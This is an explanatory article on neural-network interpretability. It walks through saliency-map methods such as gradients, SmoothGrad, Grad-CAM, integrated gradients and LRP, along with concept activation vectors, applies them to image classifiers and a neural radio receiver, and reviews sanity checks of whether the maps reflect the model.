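# Concept activation vectors and saliency maps: how they work and why they depend on identifiable concepts

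## The networks, the gradients and the two kinds of explanation

Saliency maps and concept activation vectors are two ways to explain the output of a trained neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers set by training rather than by a programmer. A saliency map scores each element of one input, such as each pixel of a photograph, by how much a chosen output depends on it. A concept activation vector, or CAV, represents a property that a person has defined with examples, such as stripes, as a direction among the numbers the network computes internally. An analyst can then measure how an output responds when those numbers shift in that direction.

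Researchers developed both techniques on image classifiers, and their early motive was practical. Zeiler and Fergus complained in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) that without understanding how and why these networks succeed, people can improve them only by trial and error. Other people want explanations that a printout of the network's numbers wouldn't give them. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) mentions a loan applicant who wants to know why the bank refused, a doctor who has to work alongside a model, and a scientist who hopes to learn something from one.

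### One photograph through a classifier

GoogLeNet is a convenient example. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014) and entered it in that year's ImageNet competition, where networks sort photographs into 1,000 named classes. A photograph of a zebra reaches the network as 224 by 224 pixels, each with three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue, which makes 150,528 numbers in total.

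A layer is one stage of the calculation, which takes the numbers from the previous stage and computes new ones. GoogLeNet's first layer slides 64 small filters across the picture, each covering a patch of 7 by 7 pixels, and produces a grid of 112 by 112 positions with 64 numbers at each. Later layers shrink the grid and apply more filters. About halfway through, at layer 4d, the grid has 14 by 14 positions with 528 numbers at each. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an interactive article about this network, pictures such a layer as a cube, with two axes for the position in the image and a third for the detector that produced the number. Machine-learning papers call this third axis the channel. The layer's activation for this photograph is the cube at 4d unrolled into a single list of 103,488 numbers.

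GoogLeNet averages its last grid down to 1,024 numbers and uses them to compute one number per class, called a logit. The final step, the softmax, raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so that the outputs are positive and add up to one, like probabilities.

Explanation methods usually work on the logit rather than the probability. In a network with only two classes, a logit of 5 for zebra and 4 for horse gives zebra a softmax probability of 73%. If the horse logit drops to 2, zebra's probability rises to 95%, although the zebra logit has not changed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the logit to generate images that represent a class, because a procedure that maximises the class's probability can succeed by lowering the logits of other classes.

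The network's inputs and outputs are easy to interpret, since a pixel has a colour and a logit has a class name. The 103,488 numbers in between have no labels, though most of the computation happens there. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* shows detectors for edges in the earlier layers and for shapes and parts of objects in the later ones, including several that respond to floppy ears.

### Gradients and directions

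Both methods depend on the gradient, which Mucsányi and colleagues introduce with a picture of a cat. One pixel has a red value of 232. If that value rises to 233 and nothing else changes, the network's cat score falls from 96.5% to 96.4%. The change in the score divided by the change in the red value approximates a derivative, the rate at which the output changes with that one number. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one for every input number.

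In practice, researchers compute the gradient by backpropagation, which is also used in training. It takes one forward and one backward run through the network to get the whole gradient. Estimating the gradient by changing each input number slightly would take 150,529 runs for GoogLeNet, one for each input number and one for the unchanged picture.

The gradient can be taken with respect to any layer. For example, if a layer has only two numbers, *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, and the rest of the network computes the logit as *a* × *b* + 2 × *b*, the logit is 4. Raising *a* by 0.01 increases the logit to 4.01, a rate of 1. Raising *b* by 0.01 instead increases it to 4.04, a rate of 4, so the gradient is (1, 4).

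Both numbers can also change together, for example in the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. The rate of change along that path is the directional derivative, which can be computed from the gradient without running the network again. Multiplying the gradient and the direction entry by entry and adding the products gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.8. The direction (0.8, −0.6) gives 0.8 − 2.4 = −1.6, so a small step that way lowers the logit. A saliency map uses the separate entries of the gradient at the input, while a concept test uses a directional derivative at an intermediate layer, along a direction that represents the concept.

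These rates hold only for small steps. A step of length one along (0.6, 0.8) raises the toy logit from 4 to 8.28, an increase of 4.28 rather than the 3.8 calculated from the gradient. The mismatch can be far larger in a deep network, because its function curves much more sharply than this one.

### What the two methods were for

Simonyan and colleagues used saliency maps to rank the pixels of a given image by their influence on the score of a given class. If a classifier multiplied each pixel by a fixed weight and added up the results, the sizes of the weights would give this ranking. A deep network has no fixed weight per pixel, so they used the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels, computed at that image. This approximates the network near the image with a weighted sum of the pixels.

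They first used the maps to find objects. The network had learned only from photographs with class labels, which don't give the objects' locations. They drew boxes around the objects based on the maps and entered these in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, with an error of 46.4%. The winner, which learned from location labels, had an error of 29.9%, and their own entry from the previous year, also trained on locations, had 50.0%. So the maps tend to fall on the object, which helps anyone checking whether a prediction depends on the animal or on the grass behind it. This is weaker evidence that the maps describe the network's calculation, since a map could fall on the object for other reasons.

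Pixels are an awkward unit of explanation. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* points out that a pixel means little without its neighbours, that its value changes with brightness and contrast, and that it is far removed from an idea like "labrador". In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) describe interpretation as a translation from the space of pixel values and activations, which represents the network's state, into the space of concepts in which people think. Their method, Testing with CAVs (TCAV), lets the user supply the concept. For example, the user collects pictures of striped things, and the method finds the matching direction in a layer and checks whether the zebra logit rises along it for photographs of zebras. The result applies to the zebra class, whereas a saliency map applies to one picture.

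Kim and colleagues began with cases where they knew what to expect, and their test linked red to fire engines and stripes to zebras. They then looked for biases and found that the concept "female" mattered to the class "apron", though none of the training labels were about gender. To study shortcuts, they wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varied how often the captions were wrong, and trained a network on each version. A network that relied on the captions would do badly on pictures without them, so testing on such pictures gave an independent check on what each network used. The concept scores closely matched the results of that check.

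In their medical case, the researchers compared an expert with a network that graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the concepts doctors use scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. For eyes at grade 1, the network also responded to aneurysms, which doctors associate with a more advanced stage, and it often gave these eyes a 2. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give aneurysms less weight for grade 1.

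In each of these cases, people already knew what to look for. Stripes, aprons, captions and aneurysms all had names and could be photographed before anyone examined the network. It is easy to miss how much this knowledge helps until one tries to explain a network without it.

### A network whose input looks like nothing

A radio receiver has to recover the bits a transmitter sent. Imperfect hardware, fading, noise and interference all distort the signal before it arrives (Zheng, Chen and Yang 2020, *DeepReceiver*). Engineers have good algorithms for correcting this distortion in stages. A neural receiver replaces some or all of those stages with one trained network. The main example is DeepRx, which Honkala, Korpi and Huttunen (2020, *DeepRx*) designed at Nokia Bell Labs for 5G signals.

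The transmitter divides its band into subcarriers, narrow frequency ranges that carry data in parallel. In each short time slot, every subcarrier carries one symbol, a complex number that can be drawn as a point on a plane. If there are 16 possible points, each symbol represents four bits. Honkala and colleagues trained DeepRx on blocks of 14 time slots by 312 subcarriers, a grid of 4,368 cells.

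On the way to the receiver each symbol passes through the channel, the engineers' word for everything that the path does to the signal, from weakening it to mixing it with echoes off buildings. For one cell of the grid,

*y* = *H* × *x* + *n*

where *x* is the symbol sent, *H* the effect of the channel, *n* the noise together with any interference, and *y* what arrives. The receiver has only *y* and wants *x*, so it needs some way to measure *H*. That is the job of the pilots, symbols that both sides know in advance and that the transmitter places in agreed cells. If the pilot was 1 and 0.5 arrives, the channel is halving the signal there, give or take the noise. A conventional receiver makes this estimate at the pilots, fills in the cells between them, reverses the effect of the channel and then decides on the bits. DeepRx gets the received grid, the known pilots and the rough estimates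 at the pilot cells, and does the rest in one pass.

Any receiver's performance depends on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is signal power divided by noise power. Engineers give it in decibels. At 0 dB the two powers are equal, and every further 10 dB multiplies the ratio by ten. Tuononen, Korpi and Hautamäki (2024), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Network-Based Receiver Under Varying Signal-To-Noise Ratios*, simulated signals from −10 dB, where the noise is ten times stronger than the signal, to 25 dB, where the signal is about 300 times stronger. They name two more quantities that radio experts reason with: Doppler spread, which grows as the transmitter or receiver moves faster, and delay spread, which measures how far apart in time the signal's echoes arrive.

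DeepRx outputs a soft bit for every bit position in every cell. A soft bit is a signed number whose sign gives the more likely value of the bit and whose size gives the confidence. It is the logarithm of the odds, so zero means both values are equally likely and 2.2 means odds of about nine to one. A later stage, the decoder, uses these confidences to correct errors. Anyone who computes gradients of soft bits should check the sign convention first, because it varies even within the DeepRx paper, where a positive value means 0 in the formula for the conventional receiver but 1 in the training formula.

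The software processes the grid as an image with a height and a width. With two receiving antennas, each cell holds ten numbers, where a pixel holds three. Like GoogLeNet, DeepRx is a convolutional network that slides filters over its input, so the code that draws a saliency map for a zebra will run on it with few changes. A person who looks at the grid sees speckle. An engineer knows which cells hold pilots, so a map that highlighted them would mean something to her, but the other cells contain no recognizable features like an ear or a stripe. The outputs are also hard to interpret. GoogLeNet has 1,000 named logits, while DeepRx has eight outputs per cell, or 34,944 for the grid, and each corresponds to a bit that a simulator drew at random. The transmitted bits served as the training labels, so nobody had to say what any example showed. Honkala and colleagues count this as an advantage,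 and it is useful for training.

Tuononen and colleagues say that most methods for finding concepts in networks were designed for images, and that it is unclear how to apply them to a receiver. They had some interest in pointing out this gap because they were introducing their own method, but the description above supports their claim.

### Two meanings of "identifiable"

The term "identifiable concept" has two senses, and research on explanation requires both. It is therefore too simple to say that photographs contain identifiable concepts and radio grids do not.

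In the everyday sense, a concept is identifiable if people can name it, recognise it in an input and collect examples of it, as they can with stripes. Much of what a network learns may not meet this standard, even when the inputs are photographs. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives the example of the shimmering column of light where the sun strikes rippling water, a familiar sight for which English has no good word. It also says that networks may learn abstractions completely alien to people.

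In the statistical sense, a quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible answer, apart from harmless differences such as the order in which the parts are listed or the scale on which they are measured. In the radio formula, if there is no noise and 6 arrives, the transmitter may have sent 2 through a channel of 3, or 3 through a channel of 2. The 6 alone doesn't determine which, but a pilot does, because it fixes one of the two factors. The same problem arises with image classifiers. Mucsányi and colleagues warn that inputs and labels alone may not be enough to determine which cue a prediction should rest on. For example, if every car in the training set is on a road, the labels fit "car" and "road" equally well.

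A concept can have either property without the other. People easily recognise stripes, whether or not it can be proved that a network's activations determine a unique direction for them, and a mathematical procedure may recover a unique direction that nobody can name. SNR falls in between, because engineers can define it exactly and set it to any value in a simulator, but people do not recognise it by looking at the grid.

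The software runs on either kind of network, so getting a saliency map or a concept score doesn't show that anyone has learned anything. What must be true of a network and its users for either method to explain something?

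## Computing a saliency map

Software for making saliency maps leaves several decisions to the user. She picks one output to explain and a rule for scoring the pixels, and some rules also need a reference image to compare against. She then decides how to combine each pixel's three colour scores into one and how to draw the result. Two people who start from the same photograph and the same network can therefore end up with quite different pictures.

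### Which output

Computing a gradient requires a single number to differentiate. This is usually the logit of the class that the network ranked first, but it can be the logit of any class. If the network labelled a zebra as a horse, the map for "zebra" may be more useful than the map for "horse". *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) extends the choice to any differentiable number inside a network, such as the score of one word in a generated caption.

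Probabilities work less well than logits because their derivatives shrink as the network becomes more confident. In the earlier example with only zebra and horse as classes, the derivative of the zebra probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*) times the derivative of the difference between the zebra and horse logits. The map therefore highlights what separates zebras from horses, which may be what the user wants to know. But the factor *p*(1 − *p*) falls from 0.2 when *p* is 73% to 0.05 at 95% and 0.001 at 99.9%. Differentiating the difference between the logits directly shows the same contrast without this shrinking. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) did something similar for photographs with two kinds of object in them. It computed a map for each class, rescaled both to run from 0 to 1, and subtracted one from the other.

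### Rules that use the gradient at the photograph

The simplest rule is the plain gradient,

*Mᵢ* = ∂*S* / ∂*xᵢ*

where *S* is the chosen logit and *xᵢ* is one of the input numbers. The whole map costs one backpropagation. A large value, as Simonyan and colleagues put it, marks a pixel that needs only a small change to move the score a lot.

These maps are usually speckled, and their bright points only roughly match the parts a person would pick out. Smilkov and colleagues guessed that the speckle comes from abrupt changes in the gradient. Networks of this kind consist largely of ReLUs, units that pass a positive number on unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The network's output is therefore roughly a surface of flat pieces, and the gradient jumps at the creases between them. To check their guess, the researchers changed a photograph by amounts too small to see. The network classified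 every version correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel varied widely. They also allowed that the speckle may be accurate, with scattered pixels really affecting the network's output.

Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of *n* copies of the photograph, each with fresh random noise:

*M̂*(*x*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *M*(*x* + noise)

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that averaging gradient maps over noisy copies of an image worked best on ImageNet photographs when the noise had a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel range, and that using more than 50 copies changed little. With 50 copies, the map takes fifty times as much computation as a plain gradient. The same averaging also works with the other gradient rules. The paper's evidence is a visual inspection of 200 images, in which the smoothed maps looked more coherent. Smoothed maps are easier to read,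 but it takes a separate test to tell whether they describe the network better.

The averaging is also flawed because the noise pushes some pixel values outside the range an image can contain, as *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out. For a completely black pixel, half of the noisy values are darker than black. *AdaptGrad* reports noise from such samples in almost every SmoothGrad map, in a proportion of up to 12.6%.

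Another rule multiplies the gradient by the input:

*Rᵢ* = *xᵢ* × ∂*S* / ∂*xᵢ*

Multiplying the gradient by the input takes about as much computation as the plain gradient. The method was meant to produce sharper maps, but *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) gives a better reason to use it. Suppose a model predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar would add more in the second investment. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 and the second only $10,000. The gradient ranks the inputs by the effect of a small change, while the product ranks them by how much they contributed to the prediction. The product gives the exact contributions in a linear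 model but only approximates them in a deep network, which is nonlinear.

Multiplying the gradient by the input gives any pixel with the value 0 a score of 0, even if the network depends on it. Smilkov and colleagues illustrate this with a black ball on a white background. If black has the value 0, the ball gets a score of 0 even if the network depends on it entirely. Which colours are affected depends on the encoding. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average image from their training data, so in their network 0 stands for an average colour, and pixels of that colour would score 0 instead.

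Guided backpropagation changes the backward run itself. When ordinary backpropagation reaches a ReLU, it passes the gradient on if the ReLU's input was positive in the forward run, and otherwise sends back zero. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added a second condition, that the arriving gradient must be positive as well:

*R*(below) = *R*(above) if input > 0 and *R*(above) > 0, otherwise 0

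If a ReLU had a forward input of 3 and receives a gradient of −2 on the backward pass, ordinary backpropagation passes on −2 and guided backpropagation passes on 0. Springenberg and colleagues wanted to see which parts of an image excite a given unit, and dropping the negative gradients gave much sharper pictures with only one backward pass. The result is no longer the gradient of any function, and they call it an imputed version of the gradient. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that the guided map for "cat" was almost identical to the one for "dog", so a user learns very little from these maps about why the network chose one over the other.

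### A coarser map from a deeper layer

Grad-CAM was their answer. It leaves the pixels alone and works at the last convolutional layer, where each channel responds to something fairly complex but the numbers still have a position in the image. If *Aₖ* is the grid of activations for channel *k*, and *Z* is the number of positions in it, then

*αₖ* = (1/*Z*) × Σ (over positions) ∂*S* / ∂*Aₖ*

*L* = ReLU( Σₖ *αₖ* × *Aₖ* )

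The weight *αₖ* measures how strongly the logit responds to channel *k* on average. If two channels have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, the map's value is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 at a position where their activations are 4 and 1. Where the activations are 1 and 5, the sum is −0.5, which the ReLU sets to 0. Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because those positions probably belong to other classes, and without the ReLU the maps sometimes also highlighted other objects.

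Computing the map takes one forward run and part of a backward run, but the result is blurry. In VGG-16, a popular network of that period, the last convolutional grid has 14 by 14 positions, so each one corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels and the software has to interpolate between them. The blur matters little for locating the object. On the ImageNet localisation task, with one guess allowed per image, boxes from Grad-CAM maps had an error of 56.5%, against 61.1% for boxes from plain gradients on the same network. A user who needs finer detail can multiply the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, but that detail then comes from guided backpropagation, which barely distinguishes cats from dogs.

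The map is especially easy to interpret for GoogLeNet, because each logit is a weighted sum of the channel averages from the last grid. The gradient is therefore the same at every position, and *αₖ* is the class's weight for channel *k*, up to a constant. Before the final ReLU, the values in the map add up to the logit, apart from a fixed offset. Few other maps have such an exact meaning, though this one still describes only the last step of the calculation.

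### When the gradient is zero

A feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network of one input and one ReLU:

*f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*)

Suppose a model's output equals *x* between 0 and 1 and stays at 1 for any larger *x*. For an input of 2, the gradient is 0, since a slightly larger or smaller input changes nothing. Gradient times input is 2 × 0, also 0. Yet the input does affect the output, which would be 0 if the input were 0. SmoothGrad helps only if its noise is strong enough to push some copies of the input below 1. A classifier might saturate in this way if ten stripes were enough for a confident "zebra" and the photograph contained thirty.

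Their method, integrated gradients, collects the gradient along the way from a baseline *x′* to the input *x*:

*IGᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*/∂*xᵢ* (*x′* + *t*(*x* − *x′*)) d*t*

Here *F* is the chosen output and *t* is the fraction of the path travelled. The integral is the average gradient along a straight line, and the factor in front is the change in input *i*. In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change of 2 gives 1, which equals *f*(2) − *f*(0).

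The two numbers agree for any network and any number of pixels, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. To prove it, let *g*(*t*) = *F*(*x′* + *t*(*x* − *x′*)) be the output at each point on the path. By the chain rule,

*g′*(*t*) = Σᵢ (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∂*F*/∂*xᵢ* (*x′* + *t*(*x* − *x′*))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the left side into *g*(1) − *g*(0), which is *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*), and the right side into the sum of all the *IGᵢ*. The creases in a ReLU network don't change this result as long as the path only crosses them, because single points don't affect an integral.

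A computer replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. For the toy function, five steps give 0.8 and 25 steps give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 steps to approximate the integral to within 5%, and up to 1,000 for a translation network. Each step requires computing a gradient. By completeness, the scores should add up to the actual difference in output, so a user can compare the two and take more steps if they disagree. This check only detects too few steps, so a map can pass it and still be misleading.

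*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the main alternative to raw gradients. LRP starts with the class score and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 3 and its two inputs contributed 4 and 2 to its sum, they receive 2 and 1. *What is relevant in a text document?* states the guiding principle that the relevances in every layer add up to the class score, though in practice the constants that a network adds to its sums can absorb part of it. Users combine several rules for dividing the relevance. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, for instance, applies one rule to the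 final classification layer and another to the convolutional layers. The most basic rule, the ε-rule, adds a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. Ancona and colleagues proved that this rule gives the same map as gradient times input in a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs. Propagating relevance backwards therefore does not by itself solve the saturation problem. For the saturated toy function, the ε-rule gives the input a score of 0 and credits the whole output to the constant 1.

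### Choosing the baseline

The scores from integrated gradients depend on a baseline that the user supplies. In the toy example, a baseline of 0 gives the input a score of 1, a baseline of 0.5 gives it 0.5, and a baseline of 1.5 gives it 0. Each score is the correct difference between the model's output at the input and its output at that baseline.

When the input has more than one pixel, the baseline also affects how the score is divided among them. Suppose a network outputs the smaller of two pixel values, and the input is (1, 3), so the output is 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the first pixel is the smaller one all along the path, so it receives the full score of 1. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first pixel's value doesn't change along the path, so it receives 0 and the second pixel receives 1. The network outputs 0 for both baselines, and both maps pass the completeness check, even though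 they assign the full score to different pixels.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose score is near zero, so that the map can be read as explaining the output itself rather than its difference from the baseline's output. This makes sense for probabilities, but a logit of zero has no special meaning, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. An explanation of a logit should therefore also report the logit's value at the baseline. They also recommend that the baseline contain no signal. A photograph of a microscope with a small, carefully designed perturbation can have a score of zero for "elephant", but a map computed relative to it would partly reflect the microscope.

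The baseline chosen for photographs was black. An image of pure noise also shows no object, but black produced cleaner edges. However, a pixel that equals its baseline value always scores 0, because its value doesn't change between the baseline and the photograph. A black ball therefore can't score against a black baseline. With a white baseline, the ball can score but the white background can't. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats this as a general problem, because every baseline contains an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing. The practical response is to run the same photograph against several baselines and distrust whatever appears with only one. People can at least look at a black or noisy photograph and agree that it shows nothing, but it is much less obvious what would count as "nothing" in a grid of radio samples.

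The straight path is also a choice, since any smooth path from the baseline to the input gives a complete map, by nearly the same proof. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line because it treats interchangeable inputs alike, and they claimed that no other single path does. Critics later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) offered revised sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. Such axioms help only a user who cares about them. For the network that outputs the smaller of two values, an older method from economics averages over the orders in which the pixels could change and gives each pixel half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either this answer or the one from integrated gradients is somewhat subjective.

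Other researchers replaced the straight path to reduce noise. On a straight path, every pixel brightens at the same rate, so the intermediate images are dim versions of the photograph. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) uses a path that depends on the network and changes the least important pixels first. In its example of a flower pot, this left less noise outside the pot.

### From three colours to a picture

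All the pixel-level rules produce three scores per pixel, for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value, so gradients of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 give the pixel a score of 0.5. This suits the plain gradient, which is used to find whether any small change to the pixel would matter. For integrated gradients, adding the three signed scores is better because the total over the picture then still equals the difference in output. However, scores of 3 and −3 cancel, so a pixel with two strong, opposite effects looks irrelevant.

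Colouring the map also requires deciding whether to keep the gradient's sign. The sign is informative in pictures of white handwritten digits on black, where a positive gradient means that more ink would support the class. On ImageNet, Smilkov and colleagues got clearer maps without signs. They suspect that the sign there depends mostly on the surroundings, because brightening a dark ball on a light background lowers the contrast, while brightening a light ball on a dark background raises it. Ancona and colleagues object that dropping the sign hides evidence against a class, and their experiments showed that such evidence exists. But they also found that the gradient rules often got the sign wrong on a large ImageNet network. An unsigned map of a photograph therefore loses some information, though perhaps less than their objection suggests.

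A few pixels usually have values far above the rest, and if they set the scale, the map comes out almost black. Capping the values at the 99th percentile solves this. The cap should be the same for all maps being compared, because a map scaled to its own maximum looks equally bright whether its gradients are large or tiny.

Some people multiply the finished map by the photograph or draw it on top, so the outlines that appear may come from the photograph rather than the map. When the two are multiplied, a black-and-white edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the product even where the map has none. Showing the map by itself next to the photograph avoids this confusion.

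### On newer networks

These rules date from 2013 to 2017, and researchers still build on them. *AdaptGrad* revises SmoothGrad, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the path used in integrated gradients. Papers that refine the rules can't establish how often practitioners use each one.

The formulas apply unchanged to convolutional networks. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the photograph into patches, represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token, and mix the tokens through a step called attention. The plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients need only the derivatives with respect to the pixels, so they also work unchanged on transformers. Guided backpropagation relies on a rule for ReLUs, which doesn't apply to a transformer that uses smoother units instead.

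Grad-CAM needs a grid, which the user can rebuild by putting the patch tokens back in their places, but she has to choose the layer carefully. Many vision transformers compute the logits from one extra token that gathers information from the patches. In these models, the patch tokens no longer influence the logit after the last round of attention, so a Grad-CAM map computed there is blank. LRP needs more work, because attention multiplies activations by one another while the ε-rule divides up sums. Ancona and colleagues met the same difficulty in an older kind of language network that also contains multiplications, where LRP worked only after other researchers had adjusted its rules.

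### Where, but not what

Whichever rule is used, a saliency map assigns a number to each location in the input. The plain gradient gives the output's sensitivity to that location, while the contribution rules give the location's share of the output. Neither identifies the feature there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows a map for a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker with a black eye and a red stripe on its head. The map highlights the eye and the stripe but doesn't reveal whether the network used the stripe's redness, its shape, or both. Maps for other birds in the same collection also nearly always highlighted the head or upper body, so the highlighted region hardly distinguished one species from another.

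The bright region may cover only the most distinctive part of the object, so it isn't a reliable outline. When Simonyan and colleagues needed outlines for the localisation contest, they took only the top 5% of the pixels as a sample of the object and used a separate program to extend it to neighbouring areas of similar colour.

One number per pixel also can't show how pixels work together. Suppose a network multiplies two pixels, both with a value of 1, so that the output is 1. From a black baseline, integrated gradients gives each pixel 0.5, but blackening either one reduces the output to 0. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the rules they compared, including integrated gradients and gradient times input, can predict the effect of removing every possible group of pixels unless the network behaves linearly.

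The viewer fills these gaps with what she already knows. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease and found positive scores around the rims of small spots and negative scores inside them. They concluded that the network attends to the boundaries of lesions. They supplied the word "lesion" themselves, having marked the lesions on the photograph by eye and compared the map with their marks.

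## Testing whether a saliency map reflects the model

An image can look as convincing as those retina maps even if it doesn't depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps from an ImageNet classifier with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output.

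Researchers test a saliency map by changing something whose effect on a faithful map they can predict, then checking whether the map changes as predicted. They test it indirectly because nobody has a correct map for the photograph to compare it with.

### Randomising the weights

A network's weights, the numbers set by training, hold everything it has learned. If replacing them with random numbers leaves a saliency map unchanged, the map can't have depended on what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of Inception v3, a later relative of GoogLeNet, in 17 steps from the logits down to the first layer, and recomputed the maps after each step. They compared the maps using rank correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM). Rank correlation is 1 when two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. SSIM compares two pictures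 patch by patch.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation and its product with Grad-CAM failed. The guided backpropagation map still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph at the last step, when the network's outputs were meaningless.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the bird stayed recognisable through several steps of randomisation. The unsigned maps also stayed correlated with the originals, but the correlation for signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The bird stayed recognisable because both methods multiply by the pixel values. For example, the black background of a handwritten digit scores 0 under any weights, so the maps from a trained and a random network match over most of the image.

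A slower version of the test involves training networks on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues did this until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels. The networks then did no better than chance on new images. The gradient maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit in the image.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to the way the test measures change. One factor in SSIM is

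(2*σ*(AB) + *C*) / (*σ*(A)² + *σ*(B)² + *C*)

where *σ*(AB) is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, *σ*(A)² and *σ*(B)² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. Identical maps give 1. For two maps of independent noise the covariance is about zero, so with variances of 1 and *C* = 0.01 the factor is 0.005. A rule that ignored the network and returned fresh noise every time would therefore pass with an excellent score, and the plain gradient may owe part of its pass to its speckle.

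They also pointed out that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers barely respond to the surface of a lake, the higher layers can't use it, and a faithful map should mark the lake as unimportant both before and after randomisation. In their own test, which covered parts of the image with blurred patches, guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient. Several of these researchers had a stake in the result, because they had invented LRP, which scores badly under randomisation. Their point about noise is algebra, though, so it holds regardless of that stake. Their point about lower layers is much weaker once every layer is random, and guided backpropagation's maps didn't change even then.

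In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) attributed guided backpropagation's earlier failure to the photographs used in the test. An ImageNet picture usually has one object in the middle, and an untrained network may respond to it because nothing else is there. So they made pictures with two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a particular group of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random one, so it passed this test, as did the plain gradient.

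The 2018 paper's statement that some methods are independent of the model is therefore too strong, at least for guided backpropagation. Its warning about ordinary photographs still holds and is consistent with the cat-and-dog result of Selvaraju and colleagues. The good result for the plain gradient has also held up. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test on eight methods and found that all those that leave backpropagation unmodified give different maps when the weights are randomised. A test run today should randomise every layer, compare signed maps as well as unsigned ones, and include a map of pure noise as a control. The test's score is a poor way to rank the methods that pass.

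### Shifting the inputs

The same photograph can be stored with black as 0 or as −1. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, used this to build two networks that must have the same explanation. The first classified handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. For the second, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and changed the constants in the first layer to cancel the shift.

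A single unit with a weight of 2 and a constant of 1 turns an input of 0.5 into 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 2. After the shift, the input is −0.5, and the unit still gives 2 × (−0.5) + 3 = 2 if its constant is 3. After this step, the two networks do the same calculation. Both classified 98.3% of the digits correctly, and they gave the same output for every digit.

The gradient is 2 in both cases, so the plain gradient passes. Gradient times input fails because it gives 1 for the first unit and −1 for the second. The form of LRP that Kindermans and colleagues tested also failed. Guided backpropagation passed because the two networks have identical weights. SmoothGrad passes or fails depending on which method it averages. Grad-CAM wasn't part of the comparison, but it must pass because the shift changes nothing beyond the first layer.

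Integrated gradients passed the test with a black baseline, because black moved from 0 to −1 along with the digits, but failed with a baseline of zeros, because zero is black in the first network's inputs and white in the second's. Kindermans and colleagues then replaced the uniform shift with a chequered pattern, which the first layer can cancel just as well, and the maps changed even with the black baseline. They could also choose the pattern in advance, and used a hand-drawn cat to manipulate the saliency map for a digit.

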